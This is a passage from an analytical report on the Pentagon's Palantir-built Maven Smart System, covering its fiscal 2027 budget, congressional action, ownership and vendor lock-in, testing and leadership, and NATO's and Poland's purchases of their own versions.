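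Some of the increase may also come from moving costs between budgets. According to Palantir's 2024 press release, NGA's part of Maven supplied cloud infrastructure for CDAO's work. The cost of that infrastructure would have been in NGA's secret budget. The new line covers licenses for the military services, and the Marine Corps had been buying its own. The public figures do not separate any such transfers from new spending.

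CSIS gives a higher total for 2027, $2.3 billion, as does *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. This total includes the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle management platform, but neither source gives the network's share. If the total also includes all of Mission Command Applications, the network would account for at most about $300 million. If it includes only the $1.5 billion for wider access to MSS, the network could account for up to $800 million. The smaller amount seems more likely, since the rest of the Mission Command Applications budget line largely pays for things MSS needs.

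Computing power is a further cost. Harper reported that James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary, told the DefenseTalks audience it was one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centers. The Pentagon wants its own data centers under a program called AI Arsenal, for which Greenberg Traurig lists $46 billion. Stanley described three sizes, from national centers that use over 100 megawatts to portable units of up to one megawatt for use near the fighting. Some of the computing behind MSS could therefore be funded from a different part of the budget.

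### What Congress did with the request

Congress deals with defense spending in two main bills: an annual policy bill that authorizes programs and sets rules for them, and an appropriations act that provides the money. The House Armed Services Committee approved its policy bill 44 to 12 in June (Breaking Defense, *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language*, 2026). The Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026). House appropriators approved their bill 34 to 27 on 24 June (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026).

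When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the bills in the summer, Congress had passed neither a policy bill nor an appropriations act for fiscal 2027. The Senate committee's total was close to the administration's request for ordinary, annually approved spending, and MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* reported that the House policy bill matched that request. These totals are consistent with full funding for MSS but do not confirm it, because a committee can move money between programs without changing the total.

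The fiscal year began on 1 October. When Congress has not passed an appropriations act by then, it usually provides stopgap funding at about the previous year's rate. For the Mission Command Applications budget line, that would be about $20 million a month instead of $167 million. The Pentagon could still call MSS a program of record but could not pay for its planned expansion.

The new data centers face a separate funding obstacle. The Pentagon asked for $350 billion outside the ordinary budget, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), and hoped to get it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority. The House policy bill left the $350 billion out. Greenberg Traurig places the AI Arsenal money in the same "mandatory" category as the $350 billion, so it appears to be less secure than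 the money for MSS licenses.

It is unclear whether any of the bills sets conditions on MSS by name, but some general provisions could affect it. Robertson (2026), in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, reported that both chambers' policy bills would give the military more access to the technical data it needs to repair equipment. Companies warned that this could weaken their intellectual property, though some legal scholars disagreed. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* also has a section on technical data rights and modular open systems, whose parts a buyer can replace separately.

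These provisions would help the Pentagon leave Palantir only if they covered commercial software that the Pentagon licenses. Supporters of the right to repair have mostly talked about troops who cannot fix their own equipment. A manual would let those troops repair an engine, but one for MSS would not let another company run Palantir's code.

Another provision, Section 6602, directs the intelligence agencies to write model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary information and make systems easier to connect, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. NGA is an intelligence agency, but CDAO and the Army's contracting offices are not. Moving MSS out of NGA may therefore have put it outside the direct scope of a rule that would have suited it well.

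### Who owns what

In its October message on licenses, the Marine Corps described MSS as a "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial platform that contains Pentagon-owned data and interfaces, Vincent reported. Stanley, by contrast, in March called MSS Palantir's "software-as-a-service product", software that customers pay to use while the supplier maintains it. In September he said that instead of owning software, he would "pay a license for that" and leave development to the company, according to Defense One.

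Both descriptions could be accurate if the government owns its installation of MSS and everything it has put there, while Palantir owns the code. Mazol applied the Marine Corps' phrase to the planned data centers, where it means that a company runs a building and machines that the government owns. Owning a software installation is worth less, because the right to run the code may end with the license.

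The contract terms on ownership do not appear to be public, so the middle column of the table below is partly inference from these statements and from how Palantir's software works.

| Part of MSS | Likely owner | What leaving Palantir would require |
|---|---|---|
| Military data | The Pentagon | Exporting it or reconnecting its sources |
| Connections to other systems | Perhaps the Pentagon | Adapting them to the new platform |
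| Data model, which defines objects and their links | Unclear | Translating it into another product's format |
| Applications that units build | Unclear | Rebuilding and testing them |
| Applications from other companies | Those companies | Adapting them to the new platform |
| Core platform code | Palantir | Buying or writing a substitute |

A command that owns its data could export a list of trucks with their positions and when each was last seen, and any database could store it. But the export might leave out the rule that matched a radar track to a drone video, the permissions that hid one sighting from an ally, and the button that nominated a truck as a target. Engineers would have to recreate these, and staff would have to check that they worked as before.

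The Pentagon would also have to pay for both the old and new platforms while users moved across. The change of language model is a poor guide to how long the move would take, because that change left the map and applications in place.

Each headquarters that gives up an older map makes it harder to leave MSS. Stanley told Congress that European Command and CDAO had turned MSS into a "Decision Advantage Environment" meant to replace the command's older common operational picture, its shared map of friendly and enemy forces. This was more specific than his September remark about "six, eight, ten" systems, because he identified a command and the kind of tool it wants to replace. But he did not name the older software or say that the command had switched it off. If the command does switch it off, it will have no shared map of its own to return to.

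A government-built replacement could also face a legal challenge. Palantir used a 1994 law that favors commercial products to protest a Defense Intelligence Agency purchase, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push*. The agency withdrew its request for bids before GAO, which rules on such protests, could decide. The withdrawal gives other agencies a reason to be careful about building their own software, though it does not show that Palantir was right.

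### Speed against dependence

The best argument for using one supplier is that it saves time. Stanley wrote that MSS teams had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours during the war with Iran. If six suppliers ran six maps, each would have to add the new data separately, and staff would have to check that all six matched. A shared platform also needs fewer connections, and people who transfer between commands do not have to learn a new program.

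In 2024 testimony published by the House Armed Services Committee, a Palantir executive argued more broadly that commercial companies deliver the best software fastest and at the lowest prices. The executive listed fear of "vendor lock" among the impulses that lead program offices to build their own software. Palantir gains from this argument, but the Army's trouble with CPCE, which the Army's own software center helped build, gives the argument some support.

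A single platform can run applications from more than one company. CSIS describes examples from Palantir in which MSS took in detections from another company's AI system and from drone sensors, and made them available to its own AI assistants. The Pentagon's budget line funds a secure process through which outside companies can build and release software on MSS. For example, a small company with a good tool for planning fuel deliveries could reach thousands of users without building its own map.

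This arrangement encourages competition between applications but not between platforms. The fuel-planning company would depend on Palantir's interfaces, and the Pentagon would pay it to write more software that would need adapting if Palantir left. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the most important question is whether Palantir tries to make MSS "the platform of platforms", which "would lock them in for a decade."

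This dependence could do the most harm by raising the price. In 2024, the Pentagon could have switched suppliers fairly cheaply because only thousands of people used MSS. With 100,000 users and compulsory uses such as the Marine Corps' situation reports, MSS is more expensive to replace, so Palantir can charge more at renewal before switching becomes the cheaper choice. If switching cost $3 billion and a rival offered an equally good platform for $1 billion a year, Palantir could charge up to $1.6 billion a year over a five-year license before the Pentagon would save money by leaving.

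Congress may also have made it harder to judge whether a price is fair. The Stimson Center warned in 2025 that the defense policy bill then under discussion would roll back disclosures that help the Pentagon understand what its purchases cost. The Army's agreement could lower prices if buying for many offices at once brings a discount, but there are no public prices to check this against.

Burger also told DefenseScoop that people should examine the links between technology executives and the Trump administration, noting that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, is very close to the vice president. Such ties are a good reason to look closely at awards made without competition, such as the $244 million in Palantir services that Feinberg asked officials to fund. They are not evidence that anyone chose MSS improperly, since it had beaten several other prototypes years before this administration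 took office.

A single platform can also fail everywhere at once. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. He did not say that MSS used those centers, but it runs in the cloud and so needs data centers. An attack on one center might not stop the platform if copies run elsewhere, but a faulty software update or a dispute with Palantir could affect every copy.

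CDAO has been installing local computers linked to MSS for units in the Middle East, and it planned to add four more "tactical data nodes" soon after Stanley testified. The nodes should help units that lose their connection to a distant data center. But they are part of the same system, so they don't protect against an error in Palantir's code or the end of a license.

### Testing and security

Feinberg wrote that the new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards." According to DefenseScoop, officials wrote in the fiscal 2027 budget documents that the money would "establish" such standards. US forces were already using MSS to plan strikes in a war when the officials wrote this, and the wording suggests that the standards were not yet fully in place.

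Stanley presented the war as the test of MSS, writing to Congress in May that the "question now is not whether it works" but how to extend it to the whole department. As evidence, he said that MSS had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. These figures are hard to interpret because they may describe different tasks, and he did not define either.

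Stanley also reported a fourfold increase in users and a total of over 50,000. If the total had quadrupled during the war, it would have been about 12,500 beforehand, but Mazol put it at about 50,000 in January. The fourfold increase may have been only at Central Command, or it may have begun before the war. Members of Congress would need to know which before using the number to judge the budget request.

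An operational test, in which ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions while evaluators record what goes wrong, would supply better evidence. DOT&E has published such results for the Army's CPCE. Equivalent results for MSS should include how often it fails, what happens when the network is slow, and how many errors users catch. The Pentagon could publish the failure rates without revealing any targets or tactics.

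The Stimson Center warned that the 2025 policy bill would weaken testing requirements and price disclosures. If those changes apply to MSS, the standards Feinberg promised would depend more on the Pentagon's own rules, which its leaders can change.

A former senior defense official suspected that the fast transition had left "a lot of flaws" and asked DefenseScoop how the Pentagon could know that MSS was as secure as it should be. The official was outside the program and did not point to a specific weakness. But a breach of MSS could do more harm than a breach of an older system because MSS gathers data from many systems. An intruder in one old logistics program might learn where some fuel was, while an intruder with broad access to MSS might also see which units were waiting for it and which targets they planned to attack. Limits on what each user can see should reduce this danger if they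 work.

Feinberg's memo also made the research directorate responsible for deciding whether MSS is secure enough to operate. The Pentagon had moved CDAO into that directorate in 2025, according to Federal News Network, so the directorate's leaders are now responsible both for spreading MSS quickly and for stopping it if it is unsafe. NGA was not a neutral judge either, since it ran part of Maven, but it was a separate organization with less of a stake in the platform's growth across the services.

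GAO's April 2025 review of CJADC2 is the main outside audit relevant to MSS, though it examined the whole effort to link the services and did not test MSS itself. Besides the missing framework and goals, GAO found that restrictive data rules were hindering the effort and that people had "limited awareness" of lessons from earlier experiments, according to CSIS. A shared platform could help with both problems, since one command can copy a solution that another builds in MSS. Feinberg has requested a single accountable manager, and appointing one would address part of what GAO criticized.

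### Who runs the program

Until 2025, CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts warned that moving it into the research directorate could bury the Pentagon's AI work, Federal News Network reported. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, said the move had instead let the office work much faster. The growth of MSS since then supports his claim, but it has less bearing on whether outsiders can find out who is responsible for the program.

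That became harder during 2026. After Feinberg's memo, DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands about the transition, and only two gave substantive answers. Northern Command expected no disruption. Transportation Command said it had no concerns and that MSS was one of several tools it uses. Most of the others referred questions to the Pentagon or declined to comment. Palantir also referred questions to the Pentagon, which cited operational security.

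There are good reasons to keep secret which sensors feed MSS or how it ranks targets, but they do not extend to contract values or the name of the program's director. The former senior official thought the Pentagon's caution inconsistent, because Hegseth was posting videos online of strikes on Iran. "If you're that worried about OPSEC, you wouldn't be showing these videos every day," the official told DefenseScoop, using the military's abbreviation for operational security.

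By early August, the Pentagon had appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury as program director for MSS. According to DefenseScoop, she had commanded a military intelligence brigade, served in special operations units, and led technology projects before joining CDAO. An earlier version of CDAO's website named nine leaders, including Solsbury and the director of the War Data Platform.

The Pentagon announced the office's new name, the Super Intelligence Office, around 13 November, according to Newsroom America. The change did not alter laws or regulations on AI. Stanley said the office's programs and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted." Within two weeks, however, the redesigned website listed only Stanley and Mapes.

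An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury was no longer the MSS director and that several other senior jobs were empty. The Pentagon did not confirm or deny this. If the source is right, she left within about four months of her appointment becoming public. A quick departure is not evidence that the program is in trouble, since directors leave for many ordinary reasons. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon chief experience officer, said that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail" and that hiding it during a transition damages trust. Companies that build on MSS need to know who approves their work, and members of Congress need to know whom to question about a request for more than $2 billion.

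## NATO and Poland

NATO bought its own version of MSS in 2025, and Poland signed a contract for another on 27 November 2026. Both have spoken publicly about where they keep their data and who controls the software, so their purchases help show how much of the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir a buyer can avoid.

### How NATO bought its version

NATO's communications agency, working with SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium, completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, according to The Defense Post's *NATO Finalizes Rapid Procurement of AI Warfighting Platform*. NATO planned to use the system much as the Americans did, to combine intelligence, choose targets, plan, and follow events. Janes reported that the purchase took six months and that NATO dealt only with Palantir, without holding a competition. The price does not appear to be public.

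NATO chose Maven while the United States and its allies were arguing over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). NATO's operational command still planned to start using the software within 30 days.

NATO bought Maven so quickly that some of the testing had to come after the purchase. At an annual exercise called CWIX, NATO members test whether their command systems can exchange data. An official told Janes that, for technical reasons, the 2025 exercise would not include an official test of Maven alongside the other systems.

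NATO bought the Maven Smart System mainly because its 32 member countries produce so much data. "We're drowning with data," Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, told a conference in Brussels (AFCEA, *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, 2026).

### What full operational capability means

NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. According to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026), this meant it had met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, and had full security accreditation for classified networks. David said that staff could now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities".

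An August announcement from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), used a narrower phrase, full "technical" operational capability. That seems more accurate, because the milestone concerned the software, not how well people used it. Joint Force Command Norfolk, one of NATO's operational headquarters, was due to start integrating MSS in April or May, at most twelve weeks before the milestone. Its deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, told Janes (2026) in March that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". SHAPE and the operational headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands already had the software by then.

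Most of what NATO has reported about the use of MSS comes from exercises. During Steadfast Deterrence 2026, which ended on 13 May, staff tested using MSS to automate the exercise script and the opposing side's responses, according to Major General Ruprecht von Butler, head of the Joint Warfare Centre. The script is the series of invented events that trainees must respond to, and writing one takes planners a lot of work. This is office work far removed from targeting, as are the Marine Corps' situation reports.

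David also said that more than 50 applications had been built in MSS during 2025 and deployed across NATO's operational force. NATO appears to have published no measurements of whether these applications saved time or improved decisions. The Joint Warfare Centre could measure the time saved by comparing the hours its staff spent on scripts before and after they had MSS.

Task Force Maven has only eight people and is led by two US Army officers, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Eight people could hardly maintain 50 applications for headquarters in several countries, so NATO probably relies on Palantir's engineers for much of the work, or on trained builders in each headquarters, as the US Army does.

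### What Poland bought

Poland will call its version Saturn. The contract is worth about $300 million and runs for five years from when the military's cyber command puts the system into operation, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026). The defense minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said it would benefit all branches of the armed forces, from the General Staff to the Territorial Defense Forces.

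Saturn is supposed to combine data from drones, satellites, radars and reconnaissance into one picture, and to use AI to detect and classify objects and help select targets. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026) took this description from *Polska Zbrojna*, a magazine whose publisher belongs to the defense ministry. The ministry also lists logistics, cyberdefense and training as uses, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026). Poland is therefore planning from the start for some of the work that the Pentagon added to MSS later.

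The contract costs about $60 million a year. At the Pentagon's rough cost of $2,400 per user in 2026, that would pay for 25,000 users. The comparison is loose because the Pentagon's figure includes cloud computing, while Saturn will run on the Polish military's own infrastructure. The ministry does not appear to have said how many people will use Saturn.

Poland took much longer to decide than NATO did. Its talks with Palantir went back to 2023, according to *Poland signs AI deal with ‘controversial’ US tech firm Palantir* (Jones, 2026). In October 2025, the defense ministry and Palantir signed a letter of intent, building on a collaboration that began in late 2024, according to *Poland’s Ministry of Defence and Palantir Technologies sign letter of intent* (Kusier, 2025). In June 2026, the ministry was consulting European companies to try to get out of the planned deal, according to *Varsovie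 accélère ses consultations pour s'extirper de Palantir* (Intelligence Online, 2026). The ministry signed with Palantir five months later.

Świerczyński (2026) offers a likely explanation in *Czar czy czort?*, an article for the weekly *Polityka*. The Polish military has been trying to build its own system, but he thinks that system could not match the maturity of Palantir's within a few years. After three years of analysis, the military concluded that it needed Maven.

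### Sharing data with allies

The other reason was compatibility. Rzeczpospolita reported that when Poland compared products, it assessed how well each would work with NATO's strategic and operational commands. NATO's purchase therefore gave Poland a reason to buy from Palantir too, much as the 166th Regional Support Group switched to MSS because the unit it was replacing used the system.

Suppose a Polish radar detects a drone crossing the border. If Poland, NATO and US forces in Europe used unrelated systems, staff might have to convert the report twice before an American commander saw it. If all three use MSS, they could in principle share a single data object for the drone, together with the radar track, any video and the time of the last sighting.

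Buying the same product does not guarantee that allies can share data, because each buyer may set it up differently and Poland still has to decide what allies may see. NATO deals with part of the problem through common standards. David says that its version of MSS complies with two of them, STANAG 4774 and 4778, which cover how to write a security label and how to attach it to data. Software from any supplier can follow such standards, so the wish to share data is a stronger argument for common formats than for a common supplier.

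### Data and control

The Polish ministry has been unusually specific about access. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026), written for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes a translation of the ministry's statement. It says that the military will process the data in its own closed infrastructure, and that Palantir will have no access to the data or encryption keys and no remote access to the system. According to Warsaw Business Journal, the ministry also says that Palantir cannot shut the software down remotely.

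These descriptions of the contract come from the ministry, and the text itself does not appear to be public. Polish intelligence services checked the software before the purchase, but protesters who marched to the presidential palace in early November had wanted an independent public audit and a debate in parliament before anyone signed. They had some reason for suspicion, because the public had learned only in October that Poland and Palantir had signed a confidentiality agreement two years earlier (Money.pl, *MON podpisał tajną umowę z Palantirem. Media ujawniły szczegóły*, 2026).

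NATO's public terms are shorter. David describes NATO's version as "NATO sovereign-owned", with NATO data on NATO servers in NATO data centers. He presumably means NATO owns its installation, since Palantir sells the same core product to others.

The Pentagon also says that it owns its data, so there is no known difference in ownership. Poland's ban on remote access may be a difference, because the Marine Corps describes the American version as "contractor-operated". But the practical difference could be small. The Pentagon runs MSS partly on closed classified networks, and it has not published its rules on what Palantir's staff can access.

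Poland's terms address one of the main worries about American suppliers. When the letter of intent became public, Polskie Radio's *Poland signs intent letter with controversial US firm Palantir* (2025) reported warnings about the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if it is stored abroad. If Palantir has neither the Polish data nor the keys to it, such an order would produce little.

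The terms offer less protection against losing Palantir's support. Palantir has sometimes had to help change MSS quickly, as it did after the strike on the school at Minab. Without remote access, it will have to send each such change to Polish staff to install, which is safer but probably slower. If Palantir stopped sending changes or Washington blocked them, Saturn would keep running, but security flaws would go unfixed and the models would gradually become outdated as the equipment they were supposed to recognize changed.

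NATO has more protection with language models. Rozouvan reported that NATO's version of Maven supports models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Both companies have released models that customers can download and run on their own machines. If NATO uses these, neither company could withdraw or alter a model already on NATO's servers, which is what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. NATO would still depend on Palantir for the platform around the model.

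Neither NATO nor Poland has announced what happens when its contract ends. Świerczyński calls the Polish purchase a "subscription", which suggests that unless Poland renews after five years, it would keep its data but lose the right to use the software. As far as the public record shows, neither buyer has obtained better terms for leaving Palantir than the Pentagon has.

### Concerns about reliance and the search for alternatives

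Polish critics object to the supplier's nationality as much as to its software. Piotr Mieczkowski, an industry representative, criticized reliance on non-European technology. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, which campaigns on surveillance, warned that the deal would deepen Poland's dependence on the United States and make it harder for European alternatives to succeed. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts the purchase with Europe's growing push for independence from American defense technology.

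Poland already relies on American troops and weapons, so Saturn adds to an existing dependence. That dependence can be used to argue for or against the system. A country that trusts Washington to defend it may see little extra risk in using American software. But if American policy turned against Poland, the military could lose support for its weapons and its command system at the same time, when it most needed both. Washington could also stop sharing intelligence, which would leave gaps on the Polish military's map even if Saturn worked perfectly.

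Other European governments have been more cautious. According to an opinion piece in the magazine *Wprost*, *Dane polskiej armii w amerykańskich rękach?* (Stankiewicz, 2026), Germany, France and Switzerland were moving Palantir away from sensitive data while Poland negotiated. Switzerland is not a NATO member, and moving Palantir away from some data does not mean a government has a substitute for MSS.

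Poland is one ally trying to build an alternative. In August 2026, three months before Poland signed with Palantir, Spider's Web's *Wojsko Polskie zbuduje własny system obronny. Odetnie się od zagranicznych sieci* (2026) reported that the military wanted its own AI to help soldiers on the battlefield and repel cyberattacks. A special unit was already developing the technology, and the government planned to spend billions of zlotys more on it. According to the site, one goal was independence from foreign networks.

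Buying Maven while building a Polish system could make sense if Saturn is a stopgap. The contract cannot expire before late 2031, which gives Polish developers at least five years. But Klicki's warning applies too, because by then Polish officers may be as used to Saturn as American ones are to MSS.

Part of a European alternative already exists. Under a 2024 contract, NATO is installing SitaWare Headquarters, a command system for land forces from the Danish company Systematic. Systematic also helped build CPCE for the US Army. SitaWare reached initial operating capability on 18 June 2025, twelve weeks after NATO bought MSS, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability for land command and control* (2025).

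### Connecting older systems

Systematic calls SitaWare NATO's "new" command-and-control software for land forces, so NATO was introducing another command system at the same time as MSS. The two may do different jobs, but both show a headquarters where forces are. NATO does not appear to have said that either will replace the other.

NATO officials have mostly described MSS as a way to connect systems. In March 2025, Allied Command Operations said MSS would let staff share data from "older systems, third-party apps, and even custom solutions", according to Janes. SHAPE described it similarly after it reached full operational capability. Neither NATO nor Poland appears to have named an older system it will switch off because of MSS, and the Polish ministry has not explained how Saturn will affect the system its own military has been building.

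NATO has less power than the Pentagon to require a single data platform. It can decide what software its own headquarters use, but its 32 members own most of the forces, sensors and national command systems that supply the data. The Pentagon could order its services to replace their older maps with the Maven Smart System, whereas NATO would need each government to agree.
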